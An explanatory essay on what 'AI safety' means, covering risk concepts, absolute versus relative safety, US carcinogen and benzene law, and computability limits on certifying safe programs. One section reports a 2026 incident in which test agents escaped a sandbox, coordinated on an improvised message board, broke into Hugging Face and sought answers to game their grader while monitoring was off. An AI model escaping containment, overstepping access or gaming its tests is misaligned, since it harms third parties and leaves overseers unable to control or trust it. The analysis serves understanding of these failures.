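# Is AI safety a coherent goal, and what should the phrase mean in policy?

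## What "AI safety" refers to and what is in dispute

"AI safety" has three common meanings. It can mean a property of an AI system, as when people call a bridge or a drug safe. It can also mean a field of research. In politics, it can mean a goal that governments state and pass laws to achieve. People often switch between these meanings without noticing, which causes some of the disagreement over whether AI safety is possible or worth paying for.

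In one sense, "AI safety" refers to a property of a system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to produce for governments, defines a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. Engineers often want something narrower that they can check. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that computer scientist Rajeev Alur organised for researchers with US government grants, gives the example of a self-driving car that never exceeds the speed limit. This rule is stricter than "unlikely to cause harm" because it allows no exceptions, but a car that follows it can still hit someone. The workshop's participants found no single concise definition of safety, but they agreed that it depends on context. For example, a robot that spills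 water in a laboratory does less harm than the same robot spilling it in the home of a person who needs assistance.

The research field is easier to identify. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and filtered them with keyword lists and a language model. They classed 2,874 as purely about safety, a little under 3%. Another 609 combined safety with AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies fairness and accountability. These counts depend on the keywords used, so they show only the field's rough size. Public money funds some of this work. The US National Science Foundation, together with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, called for proposals on safe learning systems in 2023 and 2024. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global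 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out an agenda ranging from assessing the risk of losing control of AI to checking whether a system works as specified. Supporting funding for all of this research does not require believing that it will ever produce a system that can do no harm.

A bill in the US House of Representatives is an example of the policy aim. It would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky AI models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). A law of this kind pursues safety by giving someone the power to intervene, and it could do some good even if no model ever met an engineer's definition of "safe".

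### Harm, hazard, risk and alignment

Safety engineering had a working vocabulary well before it was applied to chatbots. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft international standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies the methods of safety engineering to the most capable AI, adds that the discipline increasingly counts some psychological harm. A broader definition of harm is any outcome that makes someone or something worth protecting worse off. This includes discrimination and loss of privacy, which fit the ISO/IEC definition badly, and people disagree about whether they belong under "safety". The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* defines hazard and risk but not harm, which is perhaps the most contested of the three terms.

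A hazard is a condition or event that could lead to harm. Risk is the probability of a harm taken together with its severity. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives the example of a language model that produces text biased against some groups, which is a hazard. To state the risk, an assessor has to add how severe the harm could be (Khlaaf grades it "critical", because it might end in injury to several people) and how likely it is (in the example, between one in a thousand and one in ten). The ISO/IEC guide splits the probability further, into people's exposure to the hazard, the chance that a hazardous event occurs, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm once it does. A risk can therefore be lowered without changing the hazard. For example, a fence around a dangerous machine reduces people's exposure to it, but the machine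 remains as dangerous as before and the protection depends on the fence.

Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its developers, users or society intend. Many people in AI treat it as nearly the same as safety, which Khlaaf, a safety engineer by background, considers a serious mistake. In engineering terms, an intention is a requirement that states what the system is for. Safety concerns the harm a system may do to others, including when it does exactly what its makers wanted. Khlaaf gives the example of a self-driving car that is required to move into the appropriate lane for a coming turn. The car could do this and still violate the safety requirement, which is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared.

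Khlaaf argues that aligning a system with society's intentions, rather than the developer's, is not enough to make it safe, even though society's intentions surely include not being cut up. A system with a well-meant specification can still do damage in ways its authors never explored, so somebody has to look for those hazards. Khlaaf also distinguishes safety work, which protects the surroundings from the system, from security work, which protects the system from its surroundings, especially from deliberate attacks.

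Another common term in policy is "frontier model", which means a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A model can stop being a frontier model without changing if developers release better ones.

### From superintelligence to statute

Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety research to writers who worried about machines far more intelligent than people, chiefly the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom argued that superintelligence could turn out so well or so badly that research on aligning it has to come first. Yudkowsky believes that any superintelligence developed from current methods will escape control and lead to human extinction. This literature focused on preventing the end of humanity, or something close to it.

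*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, turned these worries into a technical agenda with five items:

- negative side effects, the damage a system does on the way to its goal
- reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing the task
- scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work people cannot check in full
- safe exploration, or trying new actions without disaster
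- robustness to distributional shift, meaning sound behaviour in situations unlike those in training

A researcher can study any of these on an ordinary robot or a game-playing program. The agenda broadened "AI safety" to include the work of people with no particular view about superintelligence. But the older concern remained, and Roytburg and Miller still describe the safety field by its interest in deceptive AI and existential risk.

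Governments took up the phrase in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The summit's declaration said that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", and Bengio and colleagues list misuse, control and cybersecurity among the risks it meant. The declaration also acknowledged effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. The summit led to the *International AI Safety Report*. Its 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, but the 2026 edition left these out and kept to risks at the frontier. Some official bodies have since dropped "safety" from their names, including the British institute that supports the report, which is now the AI Security Institute.

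In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such measures remain voluntary, but the word "safety" also appears in statutes. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large AI companies to disclose "critical safety incidents". Companies must disclose an incident only if it threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause over $1 billion in property damage. An incident below that threshold occurred within months of the RAISE Act's passage.

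### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little or no human oversight.) The test measured how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it puts on its public products because it wanted to see the models' full ability.

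A sandbox, a walled-off virtual computer, separated the agents from the outside world. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the set-up as "highly isolated", with no direct internet access and a connection only to an internal service for installing software. The company's fuller account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), states that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox. The agents escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the internal service.

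The agents were trying to cheat. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. After reaching the internet, agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions and tried to get them. This is reward hacking, the problem from the 2016 list, on a larger scale. OpenAI recalls a game-playing program from a decade ago that circled a boat-racing course, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. The 2026 cheating was just as pointless, because most of the agents already had the answer they needed. They reasoned, wrongly, that the grader would also check how they had found it. Booth wrote in July that the stolen material had helped the agents score higher, but OpenAI's later analysis found no improvement.

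*Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) puts the number of agents that attacked Hugging Face at about 700. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also attacked OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the activity was unethical and declined to take part, so behaviour varied a good deal even within a single test.

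OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. Booth judged the breach serious but its immediate consequences small, and added that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

There had been warning signs. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July the company rebuilt the affected service after an outage and resumed testing, but the people leading that response did not know what the message board meant. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July. It has since found that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning, which it had not switched on for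 these tests, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. This result comes from replaying a known attack, so it is weaker evidence of how well the system would detect a future one.

Khlaaf and Ajeya Cotra drew different lessons from the incident about what "safe" had meant. Khlaaf told Booth that sandboxes are notoriously insecure, and that this one was never truly sealed because it was linked to an outside source of software. Operators of nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet, and in Khlaaf's view their standard of safety is very different from that of large technology companies. On this reading, OpenAI fell short of a standard that other industries already meet. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, helped investigate the incident on OpenAI's premises. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting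 harder* (2026), Cotra called relying on better containment alone a "losing battle", since agents will be more capable in six months. Cotra's remedy is models with no motive to cheat, which is a matter of alignment. Both may be right, but their views imply different tests for calling the next system safe. The problem is also not limited to OpenAI, since Anthropic and Meta reported in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

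The House bill appeared two days after OpenAI's disclosure, which neither state law had required. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) reports that by September Republican and Democratic senators were demanding information from the company. At a hearing on 30 September, the Republican senator Josh Hawley asked why developers should not simply pay for the damage their systems cause (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

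### The questions in dispute

OpenAI had checked its containment measures, and they failed. One question in dispute is whether anyone can make a powerful AI absolutely safe, so that a given harm will never occur, or whether some chance of an undiscovered flaw must always remain. If it must, a second question is whether anything less than absolute safety is still a meaningful goal, or whether "safe" becomes a reassuring name for a danger that somebody has decided to accept. A third is what lawmakers should mean by the word. Some have already written it into law, with a threshold so high that hundreds of agents breaking into another company did not meet it.

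## Freedom from all risk and freedom from unacceptable risk

People who call a system "safe" may mean absolute or relative safety. Absolute safety is the absence of all risk, or a guarantee that a stated harm will never occur. Relative safety is risk reduced to an acceptable level for a given use. Let p be the probability that a system causes a stated harm during a year of a given use. The system is absolutely safe against that harm if p is zero, and relatively safe if p is no higher than a limit, t, chosen by a person or body with a claim to decide. The worse the harm, the lower t should be.

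Whether the probability of harm, p, is zero depends only on the system and its surroundings, but whether p is acceptably low also depends on the threshold, t, and testing the system can't establish what t should be. Most of the disagreement about relative safety comes from having to choose t on other grounds.

A clean record does not establish safety in either sense. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has done no harm, but few people would say the journey was safe.

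Everyday language leans towards the relative sense, though not decisively. Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2015), in *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, found that people often call one thing safer than another. They count this as evidence against an all-or-nothing reading. But a word can be used in comparisons and still have an absolute sense. People say that one glass is fuller than another, even though a full glass has no room left.

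### Measuring risk and judging safety

William Lowrance's *Of acceptable risk* (1976), which came out of a study for the US National Academy of Sciences, is the classic statement of the relative view. According to Richardson's summary in *Dive safety and risk management*, an article for scuba professionals, the book treats risk as something that people measure and safety as a judgement that the risk is acceptable. Measuring risk is therefore a factual task, while judging safety is a matter of values.

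This implies a division of labour between experts and the public. In *Public safety*, a September 1976 editorial in the American Institute of Physics magazine *Physics Today*, Harold Davis wrote that scientists and engineers cannot evaluate safety. They can only measure or estimate risk, and the public or its representatives must then decide whether to accept it. Davis added that the factual work on nuclear power was unfinished, because nobody had complete analyses of the risks and benefits of nuclear power, coal and competing energy sources.

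The division is not entirely clean, because value judgements come before any measuring. Somebody has to choose which harms to measure and how many serious injuries weigh as much as one death. Van de Poel (2025) gives the pandemic as a case where officials were unsure both of the facts and of what was morally right, such as how to weigh individual liberties against the greatest good for the greatest number. Still, Lowrance's distinction rules out the common mistake of treating a technical report on p as if it had settled t.

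Standards bodies use the same structure in their definitions of safety. The first edition of ISO/IEC's guide to safety aspects defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". The 2014 edition, which ISO/IEC confirmed in July 2025, defines it as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" and treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. A tolerable risk is one "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". Standards writers can look for the tolerable level by balancing "the ideal of absolute safety" against what is achievable, and they can take cost into account. They should review that level when new technology makes further improvement affordable, so a product can stop being safe even if it hasn't changed.

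ISO/IEC also warn that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. They advise drafters to avoid the word where they can and name the objective instead, so that a "safety helmet" becomes a "protective helmet". They explain "safe" as protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm, which is looser than their formal definition and worse. It leaves out unrecognised hazards, so a sandbox with an undiscovered flaw, like OpenAI's in July 2026, might count as safe until something exploits the flaw. It also leaves out unlikely hazards, even though a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying a city could easily be intolerable.

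Another problem with defining safety by acceptability is that people accept risks for the sake of benefits. A dying patient may reasonably agree to an operation that kills one patient in three. The risk is acceptable, but no surgeon would call the operation safe. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, argued that nobody should consider a technology's risks apart from its benefits, which seems right as advice about what to accept. But if acceptability also settles what counts as safe, a developer could make a system "safe" by making it more useful, without reducing the danger. Richardson says more carefully that people judge activities safe *only* when they judge the risks acceptable, which makes acceptability necessary for safety but perhaps not sufficient. Anyone who uses the relative definition can reduce the problem by stating the size of the risk alongside the safety judgment.

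### When the estimate may be wrong

The definitions above treat p as known, but in practice someone estimates it. Risk analysts usually measure a risk by its expected harm, the probability of the harm multiplied by its severity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this usage entered risk analysis with an American study of nuclear reactors in 1975. In "Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk" (2006), the philosophers Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson argued that safety cannot simply be the opposite of risk in this sense, because safety also depends on how well anyone knows the probability and severity.

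Suppose doctors have given an old medicine to millions of people and know that it seriously harms about one in 5,000. A new medicine has an estimated rate of one in 10,000, based on a small trial and a computer model. Going by the estimates alone, the new medicine is twice as safe. But a patient may reasonably prefer the old one, because the estimate for the new one could be very wrong.

One answer is to include the uncertainty in the probability. If the patient thinks there is a 90% chance that the new estimate is right and a 10% chance that the true rate is one in 500, the combined probability of serious harm is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.002, or 0.00029. This is about one in 3,400, which is worse than the old medicine, so the preference can be explained without a separate idea of uncertainty. The calculation works if the patient can estimate the chance that the new estimate is wrong, but there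 is often no good basis for doing this for failures that nobody has thought of. Möller (2005), in *Analysing Safety*, concluded that a strictly objective concept of safety is impossible because every evaluation of risk is an estimate. The best substitute is an "intersubjective" concept, based on shared judgements rather than one person's opinion.

Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, tests the idea on ships. The *Titanic* had sixteen watertight compartments, four of which could flood without danger. People believed it could not sink, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. Hansson then imagines a new ship for which the estimated probability of sinking really is tiny. An economist calculates that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they are expected to save, and recommends leaving them off. Hansson thinks a good engineer should refuse, because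 the calculation may be wrong and it is hard to see how it could correct for the possibility of its own error.

Engineers already guard against the unknown. They design a bridge to carry, say, twice its maximum load, partly because loads and materials vary and partly because the theory may be mistaken or the builders careless. The possibility of such mistakes is also a strong argument for lifeboats. But a second set of lifeboats would guard against errors in the design of the first, so someone still has to decide how much protection is enough.

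### Unlikely events that could easily happen

Duncan Pritchard, a philosopher of knowledge, objects to measuring risk by probability for a different reason. *Risk* proposes a modal account, on which the risk of an event depends on how close it is to happening. An event is close if very little about the actual world would have to change for it to occur. Pritchard is unlikely to win Olympic gold in the 100 metres, and that event is also remote, because a great deal would have to be different. Closeness and probability usually go together, but not always.

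*In defence of the modal account of legal risk* (Pritchard 2022) uses as its main example a lottery that everyone has to enter and whose "winner" dies a gruesome death. Each player's probability of dying is minute, but any given player would die if a few coloured balls fell differently. Pritchard concludes that every player is at high risk.

Changing the size of the lottery shows a weakness in the modal account. Each person has a one-in-1,000 chance of dying in a draw among 1,000 people, and a one-in-ten-million chance in a draw among ten million. *Three conceptions of risk* points out that adding tickets to an ordinary lottery lowers the probability of a win but leaves each possible win just as close. On the modal account, then, both draws are equally risky for a player. But almost anyone forced to choose between them would pick the larger draw, and they would be right to.

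The lottery may be horrifying partly because someone is certain to die, however many people enter, and not only because that death is close. Suppose instead that only one person plays, with a one in ten million chance of dying, and nobody is hurt otherwise. The death is as close as before, but calling this "high risk" sounds strange. Econlib's *Risk and Safety* puts a person's chance of dying in any given hour at roughly one in a million, ten times as great.

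The modal account does better as a guide to design. Pritchard describes a nuclear power station whose safety system is very unlikely to fail but has no backup. Disaster there is improbable but close, and a second system that starts when the first one fails would move it further away. Someone who defines safety by probability can recommend the backup too, since it lowers p. The two accounts differ when p is the same, as it is for a plant with a single barrier that fails one time in a million and a plant with two independent barriers that each fail one time in 1,000. The estimates make these plants equally safe. But if one barrier proves worthless, disaster at the single-barrier plant is certain when the barrier is needed, while the other plant still has a 999-in-1,000 chance of avoiding it. OpenAI's July test looked more like the single-barrier plant, because the monitoring of the models'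 reasoning was switched off and not much else had to go wrong once the agents were out of the sandbox.

*Varieties of Risk* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach 2020) raises what is probably the most serious objection to the modal account as a basis for decisions. A householder about to drill into the wall of a 1970s house in Western Australia wonders whether it contains asbestos. If it does, the modal account says the risk is as high as it can be, because nothing about the world would have to change for the wall to contain it. So the householder cannot conclude that the risk is low without concluding that there is no asbestos. In reply, Pritchard distinguishes the actual risk from a reasonable assessment of it based on limited information. But it can hardly be reasonable to judge that asbestos is absent from every close possibility unless it is reasonable to judge that it is absent from this wall,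 and a person who could judge that would have little need for an estimate of risk. Regulators are usually in the householder's position, so probability is a better measure of risk for them, though they can still ask how many separate things would have to go wrong before a disaster.

### One in a million, a billion times a day

Even an exact probability of harm can mislead, because it depends on whether it is measured per use or per day. Suppose an AI system causes harm once in every million uses, and people use it a billion times a day. Then it causes harm about 1,000 times a day, or 365,000 times a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of a day without harm is effectively zero.

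A person who uses the system ten times a day has about a one-in-270 chance of suffering a failure in a year, and about a one-in-six chance over fifty years. For a 95% chance that nobody suffers a failure in a given year, the developer would need to reduce the rate to about one failure in seven trillion uses. Finding evidence that could support such a figure is a separate problem. The same system can therefore be safe per use, doubtful per person and plainly unsafe for a whole country, even when everyone agrees on the facts.

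The benefits also grow with use, so the total number of harms is not the only figure that matters. If people without the system would turn to something that harms them five times in a million, the system's 1,000 harms a day are 4,000 fewer than there would be without it. The severity of a failure also matters a good deal, since it could range from a spoiled dinner to a fatal dose of medicine.

The pattern of failures matters as well as their average number. A thousand separate failures each day give the same average as a single flaw that appears on one day in a thousand and then causes a million failures at once. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, draw on the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr's distinction between individual and societal risk. Individual risk now usually means one person's probability of dying in a year, and societal risk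 the probability of an event that kills many people. The two patterns could give each user the same individual risk, but only the single flaw creates a high societal risk. An AI model that runs in millions of places could fail in this way, since every copy may share the same flaw.

### Carcinogens in American law

American lawmakers had to choose between absolute and relative safety decades before AI, when they dealt with substances that cause cancer. In 1958 Congress passed a law on food additives that included the Delaney Clause, named after Representative James Delaney. The clause bars regulators from treating an additive as safe if it has induced cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. Congress added a similar clause for colourings in 1960. This absolute standard applied only to cancer. For other dangers, regulators used a relative standard, which required only a reasonable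 certainty that an additive would do no harm.

The rule's wording stayed the same, but it became stricter as chemists learned to detect ever smaller traces of a substance and laboratories tested more substances on animals at high doses. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began looking for a way to ignore negligible risks. Econlib traces the "one in a million" standard to the agency's search for a number that was essentially zero.

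In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court struck down the FDA's approval of two cosmetic dyes. The agency had estimated the lifetime risk of cancer at no more than one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and one in nine million for Red No. 19. The judges agreed that these risks were trivial but held that Congress had left no exception for trivial risks. A near-zero rule treats the two dyes alike, even though the expected number of lifetime cancers, had all of the roughly 240 million Americans of the time run these risks, would have been about 0.01 for the orange dye and 27 for the red one.

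It can also make people less safe. The National Research Council pointed out in 1987 that the clause could keep a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk off the market while older and more dangerous ones remained in use. Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause in 1996. The new law requires "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result from aggregate exposure", so regulators must add up a person's exposure from food, water and the home. Congress kept the clause for food additives and colourings. The FDA cited it in January 2025 when withdrawing approval for Red No. 3 in food, because the dye had caused cancer in male rats, by a mechanism that the agency said does not occur in humans.

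The US Supreme Court faced the same choice in the Benzene case of 1980. Benzene, an industrial chemical, causes leukaemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) assumed that a carcinogen has no safe level until someone demonstrates one, and it set limits at the lowest level that industry could feasibly reach. For benzene, it lowered the limit in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. The evidence of leukaemia came from much higher exposures, such as those of Turkish shoemakers who had breathed 150 to 650 parts per million.

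The justices rejected the new limit by five votes to four, but no majority agreed on the reasoning. A plurality of four held that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", and that OSHA first had to find a significant risk in existing workplaces. Justice John Paul Stevens gave two examples to illustrate "significant". If the odds are one in a billion that a person will die of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water, the risk is clearly not significant. If the odds are one in a thousand that regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene will be fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. Stevens left the agency to judge risks between those two odds, which differ by a factor of a million.

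The first odds are for a single drink and the second are for a habit, so they can't be compared directly. At a risk of one in a billion per drink, someone who takes five drinks of water a day for seventy years would run a total risk of about one in 8,000. If all 226 million Americans in 1980 drank that much, about one would die each day. Stevens may still have been right that society should accept chlorinated water, which prevents deadly infections, but the risk per drink is not enough to show this without a count of the drinks.

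OSHA brought back the limit of one part per million in 1987, this time with an estimate that the lifetime risk of dying from leukaemia under the limit it replaced was well above one in a thousand. The requirement to find a significant risk had delayed the rule by years but had not prevented it.

### Who decides what is acceptable

A natural objection to relative safety is that the word "acceptable" makes a political choice look like a technical finding. The ISO/IEC definition is open to this objection because it refers to risk that "is accepted" without specifying who accepts it. The people who bear the risk may not be the ones who agreed to it. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that this has happened with AI. Governments have not agreed on how much AI risk they will tolerate, they write, and in the meantime AI companies and AI safety organisations, which have an interest in the outcome, have set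 the levels themselves. Starr held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends once the risk has been quantified, and saw it as a sign of autocracy when experts go on to make the decision.

The Benzene case gives the objection some support. Justice William Rehnquist, who supplied the fifth vote, complained that the statute gave OSHA no indication of where on "the continuum of relative safety" to set its limit. He concluded that this part of the law was invalid because Congress had handed a legislative decision to an agency. The meaning of "safe" has also changed over time. Researchers told OSHA that a factory in Ohio had brought benzene within "safe" limits in 1946, but later admitted that "safe" had then meant 100 parts per million.

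The best reply is that a stated limit makes the political choice visible, and that an absolute standard can also hide one. OSHA's policy was that no exposure to benzene was safe, yet it set the limit at one part per million. Its research arm had first chosen that figure for another chemical, because simple instruments could barely measure anything lower. OSHA kept the figure for benzene partly because a stricter limit might have meant removing benzene that is normally in the air. The regulation also left out 795,000 workers at petrol stations. There may have been good reasons for each decision, including the very low exposures at petrol stations and compliance costs that OSHA's consultants had estimated at up to $4 billion. But these decisions still involved a trade-off between risk and cost, which was not apparent from the phrase "no safe level".

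Though the justices were divided, the plurality accepted Justice Thurgood Marshall's point, made in dissent, that facts alone can never settle whether a risk is tolerable. Its opinion required OSHA to support its estimate of the risk with evidence, but recognised that calling the risk "significant" would be largely a matter of policy. This made Lowrance's distinction part of the law, and it lets critics challenge the risk estimate separately from the decision to accept the risk.

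The reply works only if somebody states the limit, the harm it refers to and who chose it. Fischhoff adds that the people exposed should have a say, though experts sometimes answer that the public is irrational about risk. *Safety and decision-making (2006)*, a thesis from the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argues that people can reasonably care about how uncertain the experts are, and so rejects the assumption that they should simply follow whoever knows the risk best. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, note that no universal standard of acceptable risk exists and that engineers base these value judgements on established good practice in their industry. Developers of frontier models have only a few years of practice to draw on, so "acceptable" may mean little more than what the developer was prepared to accept.

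When evidence is scarce, the outcome under a limit also depends on who has to prove what. OSHA had expected industry to prove that a level of benzene was safe, but three of the justices in the plurality wanted OSHA to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. Marshall objected that this left workers to bear the consequences of medical uncertainty. For a new AI model, with little evidence either way, the burden of proof could matter more than whether the limit is one in a million or one in a billion.

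## Why no general method can certify every safe AI system

Developers could avoid arguing about how much risk is acceptable if they could prove that a system will never cause a given harm. Such proofs exist for some programs, but Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no single method can tell safe programs from unsafe ones in every case. Several recent papers apply this result to AI.

The claim that a program never deletes a patient's records is hard to prove because it covers every input the program could receive and every moment it could run. One deletion refutes the claim, but a million tests without a deletion do not prove it, because the next input may be different. A proof needs an argument that covers all cases. Kang and Kim write Viol(P, x, s) to mean that program P, given input x, breaks the rule within s steps. Anyone can check a single case by running P for s steps. P is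 unsafe if Viol(P, x, s) is true for some x and some s, which logicians call a Σ1 statement. P is safe if Viol(P, x, s) is false for every x and every s, which they call a Π1 statement.

This difference remains even with a cleverer search for examples. Suppose an AI model that has studied every known attack proposes new ones, a computer tries them, and the developer declares the program safe if none works within a set number of attempts. Kang and Kim prove that this procedure will wrongly clear infinitely many unsafe programs, however good the model is and however many attempts it gets. A better model will find more of the attacks that exist, but when every attempt fails, the developer still can't tell whether no attack exists or the model hasn't found one yet.

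### A program that solves a puzzle and then opens a vault

A gatekeeper who reads a program's code instead of testing it also faces a limit. No program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop ("halt") or run for ever. Turing published this result in 1936 in a slightly different form.

Suppose someone has written a program, D, that correctly predicts whether any program will halt on any given input. D could then be used to write another program, G, that takes a program's code as its input and uses D to predict whether that program would halt when given its own code. G runs forever if D predicts that the program would halt, and halts if D predicts that it would run forever. When G is given its own code, it does the opposite of what D predicts, so D cannot be correct for every program.

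Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, applies this to an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper that must decide which of them may run. Suppose that the programs must never open a certain vault. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Take any program M and any input w.
2. Write a new program, P, that first runs M on w internally, so that nothing M does reaches the outside world.
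3. Have P open the vault if M halts. If M runs for ever, P never gets that far.
4. P is therefore safe exactly when M never halts on w.
5. A gatekeeper that could sort every program correctly into safe and unsafe could also work out which programs halt, and Turing showed that this is impossible.

Pérez-Acle takes this construction from *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues. The argument applies to any ordinary programming language if nothing limits a program's time or memory. Despite the paper's title, it does not depend on the system's intelligence.

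*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) relies on a more general result, which Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem concerns properties of the function a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. No method can decide for every program whether it has such a property, unless all programs have it or none do. The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as its length, which can be easy to check. Kang and Kim do not rely on Rice's theorem, because a program escapes a sandbox while it runs, and the escape may not show in its output.

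The puzzle in step 2 can be a famous one, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Pérez-Acle describes a program that checks the even numbers in order and opens the vault if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is a few lines long and easy to read, but it is safe only if the conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle's paper, from November 2026, treats the conjecture as open, with no counterexample below 4 × 10^18. It may not stay open for long, since AI now settles many such questions. Kang and Kim discuss 719 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI's AI produced and the company released in October. A proof of the conjecture would show that this program is safe, but the gatekeeper would face the same difficulty with a program built on another unsolved problem.

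### What a finite record can settle

Pérez-Acle also asks what a gatekeeper can learn with unlimited patience. Imagine two rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden programs. Every entry needs evidence that a machine can check in a finite time, though finding the evidence may take for ever. The paper's main theorem covers three rules:

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
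|---|---|---|
| Safety: never open the vault | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality: publish the same report whichever of two secret memos the program receives | No | No |
| Response: eventually answer every request | No | No |

If a program opens the vault at step 500, the number 500 is enough evidence, because anyone can run the program that far and check. A confidentiality leak can be harder to confirm. Suppose the program publishes a line when it has one memo but has so far published nothing when it has the other. It may be leaking which memo it has, or the second run may just be slow, and waiting may never settle which. Different opening words in the two reports, however, would confirm a leak. Watching a program can't settle whether it follows the response rule, because a request that has gone unanswered for a year may get an answer tomorrow, and an answer today doesn't show that the next request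 will get one.

The common reason is that evidence can confirm that a program follows a rule only if the program visibly does something that proves compliance regardless of what it does later. Pérez-Acle therefore advises people who write requirements to ask for visible acts, such as publishing a signed statement before doing anything else. Compliance is then easier to confirm, but it doesn't ensure safety, because a program can publish the statement and then open a vault it was supposed to keep closed.

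Adding more rules doesn't solve the problem either. For any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, there is a safe program, about as long as the rulebook, that it cannot certify. This program searches for evidence that would lead the rulebook to certify it, and opens the vault if it finds any. If such evidence existed, the program would find it and open the vault, so the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. Therefore no such evidence exists, the search never ends, and the program is safe even though the rulebook cannot certify it.

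### Time limits and checkable lists

Real computers have limited memory, and operators can stop a program after a set time. Either limit makes the question decidable. To find out whether a program opens the vault within an hour, a gatekeeper can run it in a sandbox for an hour. Pérez-Acle shows that no method that is always right can be much faster in the worst case. A program could run the gatekeeper's method on itself and, if the prediction arrives with enough time left in the hour, do the opposite. A much faster method must therefore sometimes be wrong or give no answer.

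Limiting a program's memory helps even less. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m possible states, so if it has not opened the vault after 2^m steps, it has repeated a state and will never open it. But 300 bits, enough to store about 37 letters, allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

A gatekeeper can still do its job without deciding whether every program is safe. It needs a list it can check that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. The list can leave out other safe programs. Operating systems already work this way. The eBPF verifier, for example, admits extensions to the system's core only if it can prove them safe.

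The drawback is that the gatekeeper rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured this on very simple machines, using a crude rule that admits only machines with no instruction to open the vault. The rule admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. A more sophisticated rule would presumably do better. The loss may also matter less when an AI writes the programs, since the gatekeeper can reject a program that is hard to check and the AI can then write a simpler one that does the same job.

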